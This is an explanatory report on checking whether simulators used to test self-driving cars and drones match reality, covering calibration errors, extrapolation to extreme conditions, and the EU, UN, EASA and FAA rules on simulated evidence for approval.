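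In the 2025 comparison, the simulated small car turned more tightly than the real one in both directions, with a radius 14% too small to the right and 45% too small to the left. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns, while the real car steered differently to the left. A developer who checked only right turns would have missed the larger error. It is safer to calibrate the simulator on some logs and test its predictions against others, including manoeuvres absent from the first set.

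### Making the images more realistic

If simulated images cause wrong verdicts, a natural remedy is to make them more realistic with a neural network trained on real images. The survey counts 41 studies that generate or modify sensor data or scenes in similar ways.

Stocco and colleagues provide some evidence that translating simulated images can preserve the information a car needs. They translated 5,362 simulated images of their track and used them to train a second network to estimate the car's position across the lane. On real photographs, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or about 4% of the track's width. This shows that the translated images kept the lane in the right place, but not that testing driving software on such images would give the right verdicts.

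Translation can also introduce errors. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco warn of visual artefacts and invented details, and note that translation does not correct errors in the vehicle's motion. A translator that removes a faint pedestrian, for instance, would create a false alarm, and one that sharpens the pedestrian's outline could hide a real failure. Gaussian splatting rebuilds scenes from real photographs, but Song and colleagues' interviewees still saw difficulties with physical materials, reflections and objects that deform.

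### Repeating simulated drone failures in flight

Published studies that repeat simulated drone failures in real flights are hard to find. Surrealist started from a real flight, but Khatiri and colleagues did not fly the obstacle arrangements in which the simulated drone crashed. The drone-testing competitions also rank programs by what happens in simulation. These results cannot show what share of the simulated failures would also happen in real flight, let alone what share of real failures the simulations catch.

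The experiment would be feasible. If Surrealist's hardest arrangements caused real crashes as often as simulated ones (25% of flights), a team would need 11 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04). Crashes and near misses together occurred in 84% of simulated flights, and at that rate two real flights would give a 97% chance of seeing one or the other (0.16² ≈ 0.03). Counting near misses as well as crashes would therefore take fewer flights and put fewer drones at risk.

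The team should also vary the gap between the obstacles, because the simulated drone crashed only at certain spacings. A real drone with the same fault might fail at a spacing half a metre wider, and if the team tested only the simulated spacing, they would wrongly dismiss the failure as a false alarm.

Obstacles in a real test flight can be simulated. Khatiri and colleagues mention world-in-the-loop simulation, a method by Hildebrandt and colleagues that feeds a drone a mixture of real and simulated sensor data. With this method, a drone could fly over an empty field, detect two simulated buildings and fly through one of them without damage. The wind and the motors would be real, but the gusts that real buildings cause would be missing.

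### From ordinary conditions to extreme ones

Developers can compare simulation with reality most easily in good weather and at moderate speeds, where simulation is least necessary. Agreement in these conditions may not carry over to others, as the 2025 comparison shows. All four set-ups agreed perfectly when the obstacles were on the straights. With the same car in the same room but the obstacles in the bends, the fully simulated verdicts were wrong for both kinds of software.

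A model can match ordinary data and fail beyond them. Suppose the drag on a drone grows with the square of the wind speed, but a developer uses flights in winds of about 5 metres per second to fit a model in which drag grows in direct proportion to wind speed. Between 4 and 6 metres per second, the model is wrong by at most 25%, an error that variation from gusts could easily hide. When the wind rises from 5 to 15 metres per second, drag triples in the model, but the real drag increases ninefold. The simulation would therefore show the drone holding its position in a wind that might carry the real one away.

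The form of the model matters more here than the number of calibration flights. A thousand more flights at 5 metres per second would only make the estimate of the wrong coefficient more precise. Extreme conditions can also cause effects that are absent from ordinary data, such as tyres riding up on water.

One remedy is to test the parts separately in extreme conditions. A wind tunnel can measure a drone's drag at 15 metres per second, and a chamber with artificial rain or fog can show what a lidar records. Only three of the 235 studies in the survey used such a chamber. Accurate parts don't guarantee an accurate simulation, because a strong wind also tilts the drone, which changes what its camera sees.

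Another method is to approach extreme conditions in steps. The developer calibrates the simulator in winds of up to 6 metres per second, predicts the drone's behaviour at 9, then flies at 9 and compares. If the prediction holds, the developer repeats the test at 12. If that prediction also holds, there is some reason to trust the simulator at 13, but hardly any at 25.

This works for conditions that come in degrees, such as wind, fog and slippery roads. It doesn't work for something like an elephant on the road, which has no milder version to test first. In that case, a developer can at least check whether the perception software reports a large, unfamiliar object as an obstacle, and test the braking separately.

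## What regulators require of simulated evidence

After comparing a simulator with reality, a developer still has to persuade an outsider to rely on its results. Regulators look for credibility, which means justified trust in a simulation for a stated use. Credibility differs from fidelity, which is only how accurately the simulator reproduces some property of the world. A simulator that gives the planner only a list of objects has low fidelity, but it can be credible for testing whether a car yields at roundabouts. A photorealistic simulator has little credibility for any use if its owner can't say which version produced the results.

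### A credibility assessment, step by step

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out such an assessment in detail. It covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves, and governs their type approval, the permission a manufacturer needs before selling a type of vehicle. If a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops for the pedestrian behind the parked van, the assessment involves six tasks.

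1. **Decide how much depends on the simulation.** The manufacturer considers how badly people could be hurt if the simulator were wrong, and how strongly its results influence the ADS. Some models need a full assessment and some need none. The assessor decides about those in between.
2. **Manage the models and data.** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator that it used for certification, and must be able to trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it. It documents its calibration data and the training of its staff. Models with random elements must allow exact reruns, which in practice means saving the seeds.
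3. **State the scope and limits.** The simulation might be meant for dry and wet asphalt at up to 50 km/h, but not for ice. The manufacturer also has to justify why the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results is small enough for the purpose of the test.
4. **Verify the simulator.** Verification checks whether the program solves its own equations correctly. In the earlier braking example, a time step of 50 milliseconds made the car travel 28 centimetres too far. The manufacturer has to estimate such errors, look for inputs that make the simulation unstable, and find out which parameters affect the result most.
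5. **Validate it.** Validation compares the simulator with the real world, for example on detection rates, speeds over time or the moment when braking begins. The manufacturer may validate the sensor, vehicle and environment models separately or test the whole system together.
6. **Characterise the uncertainty.** The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, works out its effect on the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

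The last task can change a verdict. At 40 km/h on dry asphalt, the simulated car stops in 13.4 metres. Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.8 give or take 0.1, and the delay before braking is 0.5 seconds give or take 0.1. The first uncertainty changes the stopping distance by about 1 metre and the second by 1.1 metres. If they are independent, the combined uncertainty is

√(1.0² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.5 metres.

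If the rule requires the car to stop at least 1 metre from the pedestrian, the manufacturer should therefore require 2.5 metres in simulation. When the pedestrian appears 15.5 metres ahead, the simulated car stops 2.1 metres away, which meets the 1-metre rule but not the 2.5-metre requirement.

The regulation also calls for manufacturers to separate uncertainty they can reduce from uncertainty they can't. Better measurements would narrow the range for the brake delay, but friction differs from street to street, so more measurements would describe that variation without removing it.

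The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and may carry out physical tests of its own. The outcome is a defined range of uses for the simulator, not a general certificate. The regulation sets no numerical limit on how far the simulation may differ from reality, so the manufacturer proposes one and justifies it.

### What a manufacturer must still drive

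The EU requires physical tests even when the simulator is credible. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of them, as far as they fit the vehicle's ODD. On a test track, for instance, the car meets a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and vehicles that cut in at various distances. On real roads, authorities check how the vehicle handles junctions and roadworks and whether it obeys traffic rules.

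According to the University of York's guidance on testing highly automated driving, simulation can show that a system copes with conditions known to cause trouble, but it is less suited to arguing that the system will cope with unknown ones. The guidance gives this as a reason to keep some tests with real vehicles. A short track test doesn't reveal many unknown conditions either, so the reason applies mainly to tests on open roads.

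### Safety cases and the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted on two sets of global rules for ADSs. Both rely on a safety case, which links claims about safety to evidence through explicit arguments. In the parked van example, the manufacturer might claim that the car avoids the pedestrian whenever a competent and careful driver could. It might argue that its simulated runs cover the relevant speeds and distances, that track tests confirm the simulated braking, and that road data show where pedestrians step out. If all the track tests took place on dry asphalt, the simulated runs on wet asphalt are much weaker evidence.

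The rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a website's record of the negotiations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria. A late amendment, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

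Manufacturers also have to justify their coverage of the ODD. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a summary by Foretellix, which sells coverage-measuring software, quotes a requirement to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge the coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests together. For example, a manufacturer could cover heavy rain mainly in simulation if it has enough physical evidence that the simulator handles rain correctly.

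Real-world testing is one of the three kinds of evidence the new rules require, so Foretellix exaggerates when it writes that miles driven are not evidence under them.

The rules also assume that an ADS doesn't learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). If it did, the software on the road could soon differ from the version in the safety case.

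### One vote, two legal instruments

The first instrument is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the parties to the 1998 Agreement on vehicle rules established by vote. The United States, China, the EU, the United Kingdom and eight others supported it. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the GlobalAutoRegs record. The regulation is a template, so it binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law.

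The second, draft UN Regulation No. 185, falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise one another's type approvals. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives members six months to object to the regulation. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which doesn't fit this timetable.

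Manufacturers may have to work under Regulation No. 185 before the official guidance is ready. The UN forum could adopt that guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### How national rules differ

The **United States** had no federal safety rule specifically for ADSs as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general safety standards, and the federal regulator NHTSA can act on defects afterwards. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked the public whether the draft was feasible and whether it conflicted with US standards. According to the notice, each country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all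 or part of the regulation, but may decline if it explains why in writing. The US vote in June therefore doesn't oblige any company to submit a simulation for assessment.

The United Kingdom belongs to both agreements. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, but much of the detail depends on secondary legislation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help by providing a uniform approach to safety and approval.

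China is writing its own regulation. Its representative told the UN working group in January that it builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A simulation that satisfies an assessor in Europe may therefore need further evidence in China.

The EU is likely to adopt Regulation No. 185 alongside or in place of parts of its own rules. It has begun to loosen its limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, starting with cars that park themselves.

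### What aviation authorities accept for drones

European operators who want to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that requires stronger evidence as the risk rises. At its middle level of assurance, an operator can prove its contingency and emergency procedures by flight tests, or by simulation if the operator shows that the simulation is valid for that purpose. At the highest level, the flight tests must cover the whole flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres in which the drone may fly) or be shown to be conservative, and an independent body must validate both the tests and the simulations.

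An operator could therefore use PX4 and Gazebo to support its procedure for handling GPS loss, but it would have to show that the simulated drone drifts as the real one does. The default sensor noise might not reproduce that drift.

SORA also limits the risk ratio, the share of near collisions with other aircraft that remains when the drone has a system for avoiding them. The limit is 0.1 where encounters are most likely, 0.33 at the middle level and 0.66 at the lowest. Most of the evidence has to come from simulated encounters, so the assumed mix of encounters can determine whether a drone meets the limit. The drone in the earlier example would meet the strictest limit over farmland, with a ratio of 0.085, but exceed it beside an airfield, with 0.225.

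In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied more on flight tests. Its durability and reliability criteria, which it has used to certify delivery drones, require a drone to complete these tests without crashing, losing control or leaving the permitted area. Manufacturers must also show by testing that the drone survives probable failures. They can rehearse the tests in simulation, but simulated hours don't count as flight hours.

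In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the agency has accepted, instead of obtaining a traditional type certificate. The proposal still included flight tests.

### Marking one's own work, or designing to the test

Critics of flexible criteria object that they let manufacturers assess their own work, and the EU regulation gives this objection some support. The regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible safety target, but Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, explain that manufacturers may define another if they can justify it. Manufacturers also choose the measures for comparing simulation with reality. A manufacturer using the simulator from the indoor-track experiment could report the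 steering angles, which matched, and leave out the lane positions, which didn't. The regulation also bars the authority from substituting its own judgement of the simulation staff for the manufacturer's.

The UN standard of a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation. A British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers compare their system with a model of a driver or with a description of good driving behaviour. If they use a model, the result depends on its assumptions. Waymo's model of an attentive driver, for example, starts at the speed Waymo's car was travelling, so an assessor would have to judge that speed separately.

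Defenders of flexibility reply that fixed tests are no better, because manufacturers design their products to pass them. A car tuned to detect a dummy crossing at 5 km/h may respond late to a child running at 12 km/h. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, argued that regulators can't define track tests for every combination of ADS and ODD, and would have to update them continually. He proposed a shared database of scenarios for manufacturers to simulate instead. Manufacturers could tune their products to a public database too, unless assessors withheld some scenarios or varied them.

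Fixed tests alone can't show that a vehicle meets the safety target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. By the rule of three, that would take 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day. No track programme comes close, so an authority can't approve any vehicle without accepting some argument from indirect evidence.

The EU regulation combines the two approaches by naming the types of track test in advance and letting the authority pick the speeds, positions and other parameters. For self-parking cars, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also has the authority set the pass and fail criteria. That is easier for a car in a car park, where the speed limit is 30 km/h and the list of hazards is short, than for a robotaxi in a city.

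### What assessors can check for themselves

Assessors can begin with the records, asking the manufacturer to rerun a stored simulation to see whether it produces the same result and looking for conditions missing from the tests. A proposal by the engineering association SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would state explicitly that assessors may ask for evidence on missing scenarios and vary the ones already tested.

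Regulators can also order confirmatory tests, which check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. Under a proposed explanation of the UN rules, in the GlobalAutoRegs record, these tests may be virtual and may go beyond the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A virtual test in the manufacturer's own simulator is a good check on the manufacturer's choice of scenarios, but it can't reveal an error in the simulator itself, because the new run contains the same error.

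An assessor could check for missed failures by picking simulated passes at random and repeating them on a physical track. In the indoor experiment, 29% of the simulated passes failed in reality. At that rate, ten repeats would have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.71¹⁰). If only 1% of passes were wrong, ten repeats would find no failures about nine times out of ten. A small sample can therefore be enough to reject a bad simulator, but it provides little evidence that missed failures are very rare.

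After approval, authorities can compare the simulated evidence with what happens on the road. EU manufacturers must report critical events without delay and submit a yearly report showing that their vehicles perform as the original assessment indicated. Authorities may request the data behind the yearly report.
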